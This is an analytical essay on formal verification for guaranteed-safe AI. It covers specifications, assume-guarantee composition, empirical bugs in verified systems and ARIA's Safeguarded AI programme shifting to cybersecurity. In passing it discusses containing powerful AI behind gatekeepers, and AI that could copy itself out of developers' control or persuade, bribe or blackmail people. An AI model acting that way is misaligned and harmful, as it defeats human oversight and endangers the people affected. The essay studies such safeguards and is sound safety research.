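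These are three different specifications:

- **Harmless:** no sequence that the machine makes will harm people. The world model must cover the human body and everything anyone might do with the product.
- **Approved:** every sequence that the machine makes is on the list. The world model must cover the machine and its possible attackers, but no biology.
- **No cell entry:** no sequence that the machine makes encodes a protein that could let a virus into a human cell. The world model must cover interactions between proteins.

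A sequence can satisfy any two of them and fail the third:

| Sequence | Harmless | Approved | No cell entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless new design that the board hasn't reviewed | Yes | No | Yes |
| An approved gene therapy that uses a virus to enter cells | Yes | Yes | No |
| A virus that destroys wheat and causes famine, approved by mistake | No | Yes | Yes |

Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong against a proof of harmlessness but doesn't apply to a proof that the machine obeys a list, which is mostly a problem of software and tamper-proof hardware. The board still has to judge the biology, and its members can make mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves warn that AI may persuade, bribe or blackmail people with the power to cause disasters. Researchers would also have to wait for approval of every new sequence.

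Ammann's test handles new sequences without a board, but it covers only one way of causing harm and is harder to carry out. She suggests extending it into a "civilisational immune system", in which scientists would prepare antibodies against each potentially dangerous protein, refuse to synthesise those for which they can find no antibody, and monitor the environment for the rest. She acknowledges that current capabilities fall short of this.

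### The narrower scope in Ammann's defence

Ammann argues in her essay that guaranteed safe AI deserves serious investment, but she doesn't claim that it will definitely succeed or solve all of AI risk.

The first limit is the domain. She thinks the approach best suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, supply chains and some research processes. It is less suited to problems that depend on individual behaviour, unless that behaviour averages out across a large population. She again excludes chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety.

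She also limits the approach to AI below a certain level of capability. It is for systems too dangerous to use directly, because they could significantly help someone cause large-scale harm, copy themselves out of a developer's control or improve themselves. It is not for systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Such a system could act in ways that no existing world model includes, so a proof based on known physics would no longer guarantee safety.

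Finally, she describes the approach as a high-security containment system from which people can still get useful answers. She doesn't offer a way to give an AI good goals.

Within these limits, Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will together cover a wide range of needs. In a comment on the essay, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and complained that its advocates discuss narrow domains when defending its feasibility and general AI when defending its importance. Another commenter thought the accusation unfair because the 2024 paper was less than a year old and several funded projects had yet to report.

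### Who has kept the strong view

In early 2025, Omohundro still argued that *any* approach to safety that works against powerful AI must use formal methods, though he now emphasised gatekeepers over proofs about the AI itself. Tegmark, in his later talk on vericoding, still hoped to replace deployed neural networks with verified code.

Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Christian Szegedy, all prominent AI researchers, co-wrote the 2024 paper along with Tegmark and Omohundro. In it, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that AI able to contribute substantially to catastrophes will increasingly need guarantees based on a world model. They don't call this the only path, and mention that it may also be possible to extract an understandable set of rules from a trained AI and prove those rules safe without a separate world model. They also want developers to keep investing in cheaper methods such as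 testing, because nobody knows which methods will be ready when dangerous systems arrive.

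## Whether verified parts make a verified whole

Ammann hopes that many narrow applications will together meet a wide range of needs. Whether their proofs also combine into one large guarantee is a separate question. If engineers can combine proofs about parts into a proof about the whole, they can build larger guarantees from bounded ones. Otherwise, every larger system needs a new proof, however many verified components it contains.

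Engineers call this composition, and they want it because it can greatly reduce the number of states they have to check. A controller with 1,000 states is easy to check exhaustively. Ten such controllers connected together have up to 10³⁰ combined states, far too many to check one by one. Checking the ten separately means examining only 10,000 states, but that is useful only if there is a valid way to combine the results.

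### The assume-guarantee rule

Few components work in every environment, so a proof about a component has to assume something about its surroundings. As Capucci and Myers explain in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026), this observation led the computer scientist Amir Pnueli to formulate assume-guarantee reasoning in 1985. Each component comes with an assumption about its environment and a guarantee about its observable behaviour, which holds as long as the assumption does. The basic rule joins two components:

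- Part 1 ensures *G* whenever *A* holds.
- Part 2 ensures *S* whenever *G* holds.
- Together, they ensure *S* whenever *A* holds.

In the water tank from earlier, the sensor is part 1, and the controller and valve are part 2. *A* is that the sensor has power and its float moves freely. *G* is that the number the sensor sends is always within 2 litres of the current level. *S* is that the level never passes 97 litres. The sensor's maker shows that *G* follows from *A*. The controller's maker shows that *S* follows from *G*, using the same facts about the inflow, the valve and the starting level as before. Neither maker needs to see the other's design, and the waterworks can replace the float sensor with an ultrasonic one without redoing the controller's proof, as long as the new sensor also ensures *G*.

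The rule works only if *G* means the same thing in both proofs. Suppose both makers document the reading as "within 2 of the true level", but the sensor's maker means gallons and the controller's maker means litres. A full tank holds about 22 imperial gallons, so the reading never gets near 90, the valve never shuts, and the tank overflows even though both proofs are valid.

Timing can cause the same trouble. Suppose the sensor sends a reading only every two minutes to save battery power. Each reading is within 2 litres of the level when it is taken, but the controller's proof assumed the *current* level. If one reading falls just short of 90, the true level may be almost 92, and another 10 litres can flow in before the next reading. The valve then takes up to a minute to shut, which lets in up to 5 more litres, so the bound becomes 90 + 2 + 10 + 5 = 107 litres. Setting the valve to shut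 at a reading of 80 would restore the bound of 97.

A proof checker can detect both mismatches if the makers write *G* in the same formal language, including units and times, and somebody tries to prove that the sensor's version implies the controller's. If they describe the interface in ordinary prose, neither proof reveals the mismatches.

### Proving the connections

Capucci and Myers describe the general rule for machines that move from state to state. Let *s* be a machine's current state and *i* its input. The function *u* gives the next state and *v* gives the output. An engineer chooses a set of safe states φ, an assumption α about inputs and a guarantee γ about outputs, and then proves two statements:

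- If *s* is in φ and *i* satisfies α, the next state *u*(*s*, *i*) is also in φ.
- If *s* is in φ, the output *v*(*s*) satisfies γ.

To combine several machines, the engineer also needs a proof about the wiring diagram, which shows which machine's outputs go to which machine's inputs. It must show that the machines' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every machine's assumption, and that the machines' guarantees also imply the guarantee for the whole. In the tank example, the proof would fail at the step involving gallons.

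Another of their rules lets engineers verify a simplified version of a machine instead of the real one, provided that every step of the real machine corresponds to a step of the simplified one. This applies sound over-approximation to components. A large system's proof can then use a short description of each part, and the proof still holds when a part changes in ways its description allows.

### Parts that depend on each other

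The basic rule applies in one direction, from the sensor to the controller. In many real systems, parts rely on each other in loops, where the same reasoning can become circular.

Suppose two relay programs each forward whatever message they receive, and each has a correct proof that it sends only valid messages as long as it receives only valid messages. If an engineer connects them in a ring, the two proofs don't guarantee that all messages in the ring are valid. The programs could pass corrupted messages to each other forever, and neither would violate its specification because each is receiving corrupted messages.

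Two extra conditions rule this out. The ring must start with valid messages, and each message must depend only on messages received earlier. Every message is then valid by induction over time, because the first messages are valid, and if all messages so far are valid, so are the next ones. Capucci and Myers's machines satisfy the timing condition by design, because a machine's output depends only on its state, and an input can affect only the next state. If every machine starts in a safe state, all the first outputs satisfy their guarantees before any machine has processed an input. Capucci and Myers's rule therefore covers feedback as well as chains.

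These conditions are enough for properties of the form "nothing bad ever happens", but not for "something good eventually happens". Suppose two programs are each specified to reply after receiving a message from the other. If neither sends the first message, both meet their specifications, but no message is ever sent. Capucci and Myers deal only with staying in safe states and leave the second kind of property to future work.

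### Stable parts in an unstable loop

In physical systems, connected parts can also amplify each other's disturbances. Engineers often use a Lyapunov function, a relative of the barrier certificate, to prove that a single system is stable. *Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (2026) describes it as an energy-like quantity that measures how far the system is from its desired state. If engineers can show that this quantity keeps falling, they know the system returns to that state without having to solve its equations of motion.

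Suppose two machines have "energies" *e*₁ and *e*₂. On its own, each loses energy at a rate equal to the energy it has, so each is stable. When an engineer connects them, each also receives energy from the other in proportion to a number *g*:

rate of change of *e*₁ = −*e*₁ + *g* *e*₂

rate of change of *e*₂ = −*e*₂ + *g* *e*₁

Adding these equations shows that the total energy *E* changes at a rate of −(1 − *g*)*E*. If *g* is 0.5, the total falls toward zero. If *g* is 2, it grows without limit, even though both machines are unchanged and the proofs about them are still correct. The same kind of feedback makes a microphone howl when it is too close to its loudspeaker.

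Capucci and Myers show how to combine Lyapunov functions under their assume-guarantee rule. They attach to the wiring a quantity called the slack, which accounts for the disturbance that the connections feed back into the parts. Stability carries over only if the parts still lose energy after the slack is subtracted, which in the example means that *g* must be below 1. Earlier work had shown that stability carries over when one system feeds the next without a loop.

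Their result is theoretical, and they leave practical tools to later work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British agency behind Safeguarded AI, funded the work and has also sought a common modelling language for systems of this kind. The result means that engineers who want to prove the whole system stable need to know how strongly the parts affect each other, as well as that each part is stable.

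### How risk accumulates

Many guarantees are bounds on a probability, and these add up. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, and each has a proven chance of at most one in a million of failing in any year. The chance that at least one of them fails in a year is at most

1,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/1,000.

This bound holds even if the failures aren't independent, because overlap between them only makes it less likely that at least one occurs. If the operator wants a total of one in a million, each part needs a bound of one in a billion. The sum bounds the whole system's chance of failure only if a proof about how the parts are connected shows that the system is safe whenever every part meets its guarantee.

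A mistake in a model that all the parts share affects the bound differently. Suppose all 1,000 proofs rely on the same statement about the world, which has a 1 per cent chance of being false. The bound for the whole system is then 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 per cent. Because of this model gap, stronger proofs barely lower the bound, and adding more proofs based on the same statement doesn't lower it at all.

Shared mistakes can also cause many failures at once. If valves jam at random, a town with 1,000 tanks may lose one in a bad year, but hundreds may overflow on the same day if every controller relies on the same wrong figure for how fast the valves close.

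The obvious remedy, a second model built by a separate team, helps only if the teams make different mistakes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), the study by Regehr's team mentioned earlier, describes evidence on both sides. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, separately written versions of a program shared many errors. But in their own tests, Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output from the same program. They suspect this is because most compiler bugs are in stages that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, and these representations differ greatly between compilers. If the same is true of world models, a second model built from different data and by different methods is more useful than one built by a second team following the first team's approach.

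### Bugs at the edges of proofs

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Such systems keep copies of the same data on several computers, using protocols that are notoriously hard to get right to keep the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, and built tools that duplicated, dropped and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. They found no mistakes in the protocols after more than eight months of looking, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

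| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocols | 0 | – |
| Shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Specification | 2 | An omission that would allow a server to carry out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

Most of the bugs in the shim layer came from false assumptions like the one about gallons. Verdi's developers assumed that a single read from the network would return a whole request, which the operating system doesn't guarantee. Chapar's algorithm needs a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a client stored "NA" and then replaced it with "Request", and a second client read the request and stored a reply. A duplicate of the first message then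 arrived and changed "Request" back to "NA", so a third client could see the reply but not the request. Chapar's developers had proved a consistency property that should have made this impossible.

One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools had generated from verified code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function in another server ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to track unfinished function calls. The code computed the right answer in the model used for the proof, but that model didn't include memory limits.

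The bugs in specifications and tools didn't make the existing servers misbehave, but they weakened the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's protection against carrying out a request twice by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug. A more alarming problem was in IronFleet's build tool, which stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed. When this happened, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries.

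For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bugs that users and developers had reported in four unverified systems over a year. Twelve were in the protocols, with at least one in every system. This supports the claim that proof removes the bugs it targets. But verifying the protocols alone would have prevented only about 2 per cent of the sampled bugs. Most were in storage and management tools, which the research prototypes largely lacked.

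Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the total counts, because the unverified systems were mature products with many more features. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, also objected that a fair comparison would measure which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The study by Fonseca and colleagues doesn't establish this. It also excluded bugs in operating systems, hardware and the core of the verifier, so it doesn't show that those are safe to trust.

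The compiler study suggests the same thing. Yang and colleagues wrote a program called Csmith that generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one compiler's version gave a different output from the others, that compiler probably had a bug. They tested 11 compilers this way over three years.

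Researchers testing CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, found six bugs that silently produced wrong code. All six were in the unverified front end, which handles the program before the verified stages. In one case, CompCert wrongly evaluated whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that can only be 0 or 1. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

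Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One of the processor's instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could generate an instruction with a larger number. The assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, rejected such numbers, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would, so the mistake caused an error message rather than a faulty program.

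Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in a compiler's middle stages, so its test of CompCert was strongest in the verified middle stages, where it found no bugs.

Both studies support using proofs for the complicated core of a system and concentrating tests on the assumptions those proofs rely on. In the distributed systems, the shim layers, specifications and tools that caused the problems typically had only a few hundred lines of code each. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests only these parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

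### One theorem for hardware and software

Engineers can also extend a proof across a boundary, as the seL4 team did between source code and machine code. According to *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), that proof removes the risk that the compiler's and kernel's developers interpret C differently. Extending a proof is harder between software and hardware, where *Formal Co-Validation of Low-Level* describes the interfaces as more problematic than those between parts of the same kind.

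In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) represented a small device's application software, drivers, compiler and RISC-V processor as one mathematical object in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, and proved that the whole was functionally correct. At each interface, they verified the layers on both sides against the same formal description. If the proofs for the driver and the processor had relied on different assumptions about an instruction, they could not have been combined into the final theorem.

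Erbsen and colleagues call this the first verification of a realistic embedded system. Earlier projects made the task easier by limiting how the application interacts with its surroundings, inventing simplified instruction sets, or using unrealistic forms of input and output. A major difficulty was keeping the proof modular, so that engineers could improve one component or expand the system without redoing the rest. Nobody had done this for even a simple device until 2021, 12 years after the first seL4 proof, which gives some idea of the effort involved.

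The achievement shows that proofs can compose across very different layers. But the proof covers only the software and the processor, and functional correctness means that the device responds to its inputs as its specification requires. If the device switched a heater on and off, proving that the room never gets too hot would also require a model of the heater and the room.

### Correct parts that do harm together

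Hatfield-Dodds objected in 2024 that safety is a property of a system, including the social and technical context around it. If he is right, engineers can't establish safety by verifying parts, because parts that each work correctly may still do harm together.

The waterworks example can show this without any people. Suppose a pump pushes a constant 10 litres a minute into a pipe that feeds two identical tanks equally, so each tank receives the 5 litres a minute its proof assumes. When the first tank is full, its controller shuts the valve, as specified. The second tank now receives all 10 litres a minute. Its controller also meets its specification, but the bound is now 90 + 2 + 10 = 102 litres, so the tank can overflow. Once both valves have shut, the pump is pushing water into a closed pipe, which may burst.

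Assume-guarantee reasoning would reveal the overflow before anyone built the system, provided that someone had included the shared pipe in the wiring diagram. The second tank's proof assumes an inflow of at most 5 litres a minute, and no guarantee about the first tank or the pump implies this, so the proof about the wiring fails. The burst pipe is harder to catch, because each tank's specification covers only its own water level. All the guarantees could hold while the pipe bursts, unless someone adds a pressure requirement for the whole system.

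Information can combine in a similar way. Suppose one program publishes a secret message, encrypted by adding a random key as long as the message, and another publishes the key. Each output alone looks like random numbers and reveals nothing, but anyone who has both can read the message. A gatekeeper that checked each output separately could correctly find that neither reveals the secret, and let both through. To prevent this, the specification must cover everything the system has already released.

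Interactions with people are even harder to foresee. A town might install 50 alarms, each proven to sound within a second of a fault. If one power cut sets them all off, the operator may silence every alarm, including the one that matters. Or the waterworks might stop its weekly inspections because the controllers are verified, so nobody notices a sensor clogging with limescale. The verified parts still meet their specifications, but they have changed the human behaviour that the safety of the whole depended on.

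As an exercise, Hatfield-Dodds asked what world model and safety specification could block dangerous outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking legitimate research. Verifying each fridge, centrifuge and DNA synthesiser would not be enough, because the danger depends on how researchers use them together.

The objection is correct, and it shows that someone has to state a requirement for the whole system, but composition is still useful. Once the town has a requirement about pressure and a model of its pipes, the engineers can derive what each valve must do and reuse most of their work on the controllers. To account for people, the model would also need to include the operator who silences alarms, which brings in the difficulties of modelling human behaviour described earlier.

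### Which guarantees compose

Guarantees compose best when the parts have few, well-described connections. A verified program can rely on a verified compiler and processor if their proofs share a description of each interface, and a controller can rely on a sensor in the same way. Parts can also depend on each other in a loop if engineers can show that they start safely and don't amplify each other's disturbances. In each case, engineers have to prove something about the connections, but they don't have to redo the proofs of the parts.

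A requirement needs a new model of the whole system if it concerns something the parts share, such as pressure in a common pipe, memory on a common computer, an operator's attention or the combined meaning of several messages. So does any requirement about what eventually happens to people, since no component's specification covers that. Proofs about the parts remain useful inside the larger model, but they can't replace it.

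The rules for combining verified components require a fixed wiring diagram, or at least a complete description of how the connections can change. A general AI, unlike a town's waterworks, can create connections that aren't in the diagram, for instance by writing a program that links two databases or by asking a contractor to join two pipes. Engineers would have to either restrict the AI to connections they have modelled, which makes it more like a controller, or describe in advance every connection it could make. Describing them all would require the same broad world model as an end-to-end guarantee, even if every component the AI uses is verified.

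## The Safeguarded AI programme's change of plan

In 2024 ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to show that people could use powerful AI through systems with proofs of safety. Two years later it had a new director and a new thesis, and its new funding for applications was going to cybersecurity, where a proof needs a much smaller world model. Mostly the same people ran the programme throughout, so the change shows how advocates of the larger goal came to put narrower work first.

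### The plan of 2024

The original thesis divided the programme into three parts, each meant to answer an objection that Dalrymple expected. The first part would build tools for experts to write models and specifications of systems such as power grids and epidemics, in answer to the objection that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, a machine-learning effort, would answer the objection that an AI trained to meet such a specification couldn't compete with ordinary AI. It would use simulation to train a controller that had a proven limit on its risk and still outperformed uncertified controllers. The third would get an organisation to run such a system in practice, in answer to the doubt that anyone would use one.

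The proposed workflow had four steps:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the setting and a specification of acceptable risk. People review every change.
2. Engineers retrain a powerful AI model to control the system in a way that is easy to verify.
3. Another AI searches for a proof that the risk stays below the limit for every starting condition the model allows.
4. A proof checker, itself verified, examines the proof. The controller goes into use only if the proof passes.

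Under this plan, the public would use the controllers but never deal directly with the AI that helped make them. The programme's June 2025 call for proposals described a secure facility where contained frontier AI would produce narrower applications, each with a guarantee for its own context of use.

Each of those guarantees is bounded. The larger ambition was for powerful AI to be deployed *only* in this way. If every developer followed that rule, many bounded guarantees could together cover most of what general AI does, but not how the applications affect each other.

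Dalrymple also planned to start with modest domains. In a later revision of his thesis, he looked for ones that scientists already understood, that weren't too sensitive to their starting conditions, and that had an existing controller for comparison. He also relaxed the standard of proof by accepting estimates of risk that only converge on the right answer, as well as strict upper bounds, so the programme no longer required certainty even before it changed direction.

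ARIA funded a first round of physical applications. One of the projects, announced by the University of Oxford (2025), was to coordinate a British power grid with millions of additional electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries. In another, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

### How a demonstration was supposed to lead to agreement

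Dalrymple hoped that a successful power-grid controller would make an agreement possible by changing what governments and companies believed. The controller itself would not stop anyone from deploying unverified AI elsewhere.

He used a simple model from game theory. Each player decides whether to commit to a long period in which it uses superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The outcome depends on how many years of research the period requires and how much of unconstrained AI's value the players can still obtain along the way. There are three cases:

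- If the period is long and the value small, the players don't want an agreement at all (a deadlock).
- In the middle, everyone would gain from an agreement, but each player would gain more by breaking it (a prisoner's dilemma).
- If the period is short and the value large enough, keeping the agreement is each player's best choice as long as the others keep it (a stag hunt).

Dalrymple's chart places opinion at the time in the deadlock, with an expected 30 years of research and 3 per cent of the value. A successful programme would shift opinion to 13 years and 6 per cent, which is in the stag hunt. The chart puts the reality after a successful programme at 10 years and 20 per cent. These figures are assumptions. Even in a stag hunt, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because a player that expects the others to race does best by racing too.

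Under this model, the programme needed physical applications with obvious economic value. Dalrymple wanted at least one whose full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Without such an example, few people would have reason to revise their view that guarantees take too long and deliver too little.

### Cancelling the machine-learning effort

The first change was to the second part of the plan. ARIA (2025) had set aside £1 million for up to five teams to develop proposals, and one organisation would then receive £18 million. That organisation had to be a British non-profit with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity. It also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applications closed on 1 October 2025.

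ARIA never made the award. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview ARIA published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He now expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the skills that the new organisation was meant to develop. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer asked why they didn't stop the selection at once. Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed to stop it.

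Ammann reports in the May 2026 thesis that the £18 million went to tooling instead. ARIA had originally planned the tools mainly for controlling physical systems. It now wanted them to cover software, hardware and groups of AI agents too.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also dropped the second round of physical applications. It had planned to select two to four areas by July 2026 and have teams deliver usable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. ARIA let the first-round projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few, but made cybersecurity the main focus of new applications.

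Nora Ammann then succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and he became a technical adviser. She had helped run the programme since before it began, and ARIA said its core mission remained the same. The handover therefore doesn't look like one camp replacing another.

Dalrymple had already described a formally verified firewall as a possible first target. Many connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran over dedicated wires but now run over the internet, where attackers can reach them. A verified firewall at each end would protect such a connection.

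At the town waterworks, for example, a firewall could sit between the control room and a distant pumping station. Its specification might require it to pass on a command only if the control room sent it and nobody altered it on the way. The proof would need a model of the firewall's processor and assumptions about its encryption, but not a model of the hydraulics. The firewall wouldn't prevent an accident if an authorised operator sent a dangerous command.

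The firewall was also meant as a training exercise for AI models. Dalrymple expected AI companies to want difficult new tasks for training, and ARIA planned to give away its tools and examples. He pointed out that a proof checker is much harder for a model to cheat than a set of software tests.

### What the 2026 call offered and funded

On 20 May 2026 ARIA invited proposals for £20 million of cybersecurity work, about a third of the programme's total budget. ARIA sought three to six "blue teams" to build and verify important software and one independent "red team" to attack it. They would work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. Every team would have to publish its specifications and proofs.

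The call's main argument is that defenders should have the advantage in "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work only by sending data to code running on hardware. The ways into a computer over a network are limited, so people can in principle describe them all and prove that the code never violates its specification.

The case for proof is stronger here than for a whole society, because engineers design computers and can know in detail how they work. A proof still depends on the specification and on the layers beneath the verified code. Because of these limits, the call funds a red team and sets a goal of extending proofs down to compiled programs and eventually to hardware. It excludes deception of users, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. By its own estimate, pure cyber accounts for only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cyberattacks.

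One suggested target is the control software for a private network built on WireGuard, a program that creates encrypted connections between computers. The control software decides which devices can connect to which others. The proof would show that a device can find and reach only what the access policy permits, even after someone changes a key or withdraws a device's access. It would assume that WireGuard's encrypted connections work and that whoever issues identities does so correctly.

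Another suggestion is a verified server for the remote-login protocol SSH, which Dougherty named as a goal of the incremental approach. People who have no hope of an end-to-end guarantee also want verified network and login software.

By mid-October 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, but no results were available. It described the projects only in general terms, as ranging "from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices". Eight blue teams at the planned £2.5 million to £3.5 million each would cost £20 million to £28 million, excluding the red team. ARIA may therefore have made smaller awards, added money or counted the red team among the eight.

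ARIA kept the call open to more blue teams after the July deadline, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave 31 October 2026 as the next cut-off.

### Faster AI progress

ARIA gave three reasons for these changes. The first was that AI had advanced faster than the programme's designers expected. Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had surpassed his forecasts.

The change of plan is encouraging for proof search and doesn't count against the feasibility of end-to-end guarantees. The programme stopped paying for a skill because it expected to get that skill free, and later evidence supports this forecast. In November 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind reported that AI agents had helped them verify key parts of Signal's encryption in four weeks, according to *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption* in The Indian Express. They worked on the compiled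 program, and the agents flagged about 1 per cent of the code for people to review, according to *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* in Tom's Hardware.

But besides proof, the cancelled effort was supposed to train AI to turn scientists' knowledge, measurements and papers into formal models of physical systems. Success with encryption software is only weak evidence that this ability will also develop without a dedicated effort.

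Faster progress does count against the timing of the original plan. Dalrymple's agreement depended on reaching the goal in less than 15 years. If AI becomes dangerous long before then, a guarantee that takes 10 years to develop may be technically possible but arrive too late. Progress may also make an agreement less attractive, because it raises the value of unconstrained AI. The same savings from a verified grid controller would then offset a smaller share of what the players would give up.

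### Openly available AI

ARIA also said that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Dual-use AI can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The physical applications were meant to show a much safer way to provide powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That alternative reduces risk only if developers withhold the chat service, or at least its most dangerous abilities.

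ARIA doesn't say which releases settled the question, or whether "openly available" means models that anyone can download, public chat services or both. The difference matters because a company can restrict a chat service but can't recall a model that people have already copied.

On either meaning, the problem is who adopts the safeguard. If somebody else releases a dangerous model, a proof that one controller is safe remains valid as long as the controller's world model allows for what the dangerous model might do. But the proof does less to reduce the total risk, which is a serious problem for the maximal position.

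### Declining hopes of international agreement

The third reason is political. Ammann's 2026 thesis reports that international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is now less likely to come in time, so the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Verified software suits this aim because it protects its users whether or not anyone else cooperates. For example, a secure login system helps defend a hospital even if every AI company rejects gatekeepers.

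Dalrymple had expected a successful demonstration to help produce the consensus, but ARIA abandoned the second round of physical applications before any such demonstration took place. The loss of hope for an agreement therefore isn't evidence that the technical plan failed.

None of the three reasons shows whether end-to-end guarantees are feasible, as ARIA didn't report that the world models were too difficult to build or that the proofs failed. It also gave up the part of the programme most likely to produce evidence on those questions. Deployed controllers for power grids or supply chains would not have settled whether anyone can model a whole society, but repeated failures even there would have been a strong warning.

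### Scope and scale

Ammann's thesis measures progress along two axes. Scope is the range of systems that people can model and verify, which widens from sequential programs to concurrent ones, and from software to hardware, physical processes, random events and neural networks. Scale is how close the verified product comes to real use, from toy examples and isolated proofs to components, whole systems, and software that survives years of changes and attacks.

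Some of the examples from earlier sections show how different the axes are:

| Verified system | Scope | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| The seL4 microkernel | Narrow: mostly software | High: in use and maintained for years |
| The small device verified by Erbsen and colleagues | Wider: software and a processor | Lower: one simple device |
| The neural network that doses vancomycin | Wider still: a neural network and a simple model of the body | Low: a demonstration of method |
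| A general AI with an end-to-end guarantee | Widest: everything the AI can affect, including people | Highest: in open-ended use, under attack |

The cybersecurity call mostly advances scale, since its teams must produce software that people can deploy. It also extends scope somewhat, from source code towards hardware. The theory projects mostly advance scope. A guarantee for general AI needs both, and progress on one doesn't automatically bring progress on the other. For example, verifying many firewalls wouldn't give engineers a model of a supply chain.

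Even the far end of the scope axis is narrower than an end-to-end guarantee requires. Ammann's description includes random surroundings and learned components but doesn't mention individual human behaviour. She lists epidemics, the climate and the economy as possible applications, and models of these have to account for what people do. But she says the goal for such scientific models is not certified autonomy. The proof may show only that a model is consistent, which is much less than showing that an AI's actions in the economy will be safe.

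### What survives of the larger aim

The most ambitious part of the original plan that remains is the common modelling language. Engineers describe a chip, a chemical process and a queue of patients in different mathematical languages, so they can't easily combine the descriptions. Ammann wants a shared foundation in which all these languages can be expressed and connected. She compares this goal to the relational model of 1970, which modern databases are based on. The language should also accept ranges of probabilities where the exact odds are unknown, as world models did in the 2024 framework.

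The new thesis also keeps probabilistic specifications, including Dalrymple's example of a limit on harm compared with an AI that does nothing. It keeps the plans for certificates, neural controllers, runtime monitors and backup controllers too. In August 2026 ARIA listed 15 of its 22 theory projects as active and seven as closed. The active projects included work on certifying AI agents in the world and on modelling languages.

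The new thesis is also more explicit about how much the method depends on the AI that does the work. Ammann treats it as an open question whether frontier models will remain steerable through 2030.

### Retreat or a change of order

The change can be read as a retreat because of what ARIA removed. It cancelled the second round of physical applications and the organisation that was to develop the gatekeeper workflow, and it stopped relying on international agreement. The 2026 thesis uses the word "gatekeeper" only to describe the earlier plan. It also calls itself an articulation of "the new programme vision", which seems at odds with ARIA's statement in November 2025 that its "conviction in the vision" was unchanged. ARIA listed the programme under "Mathematics for Safe AI" in June 2026 and under "Trust Everything, Everywhere" by August, though a new label is weak evidence of a retreat.

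The other reading is that ARIA kept the goal and changed the order of the work. The £18 million stayed in the programme and went to tools that more ambitious guarantees would also need. Most of the theory projects were still running, including those on uncertainty and physical systems. Ammann still wants to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature. One of the new cybersecurity projects is about containing AI agents, which is closer to the original aim than securing phones. Dalrymple, who wrote the first plan, made the case for the change himself and stayed on as an adviser.

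The two readings fit different parts of the programme. A change of order better describes what happened to the mathematics, since the work on models, specifications and certificates continued with more money. But "retreat" is more accurate for the plan to make gatekeepers the normal way of deploying powerful AI, because ARIA removed the main steps towards it and hasn't announced replacements.

ARIA's next decisions could strengthen either reading. The thesis leaves open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications in 2027, as verification expands from cybersecurity into engineering and decision support. If ARIA holds that round and funds a verified controller for a power grid, the claim that the programme has changed the order of its work will be much more convincing. There is little time for such a project, because the programme is due to end in December 2027.

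## Whether narrow work leads to the larger goal

In her 2026 thesis, Ammann lists as an open question how ARIA can keep its investment from ending as "a narrow technical result" and make it a stepping stone to further work. Narrow work could help towards a guarantee for general AI in five ways:

| What narrow work could supply | What a guarantee for general AI could reuse | What it would still lack |
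|---|---|---|
| Provers and other tools | Programs that find, store and check proofs | A model of the world to prove things about |
| A trusted base | Verified kernels, compilers and processors for a gatekeeper to run on | A rule for what the gatekeeper should let through |
| Specifications and models | Descriptions of protocols, processors and machines | Descriptions of people, institutions and most of biology |
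| Demonstrations | Evidence that verification works in real products | Evidence about open-ended domains |
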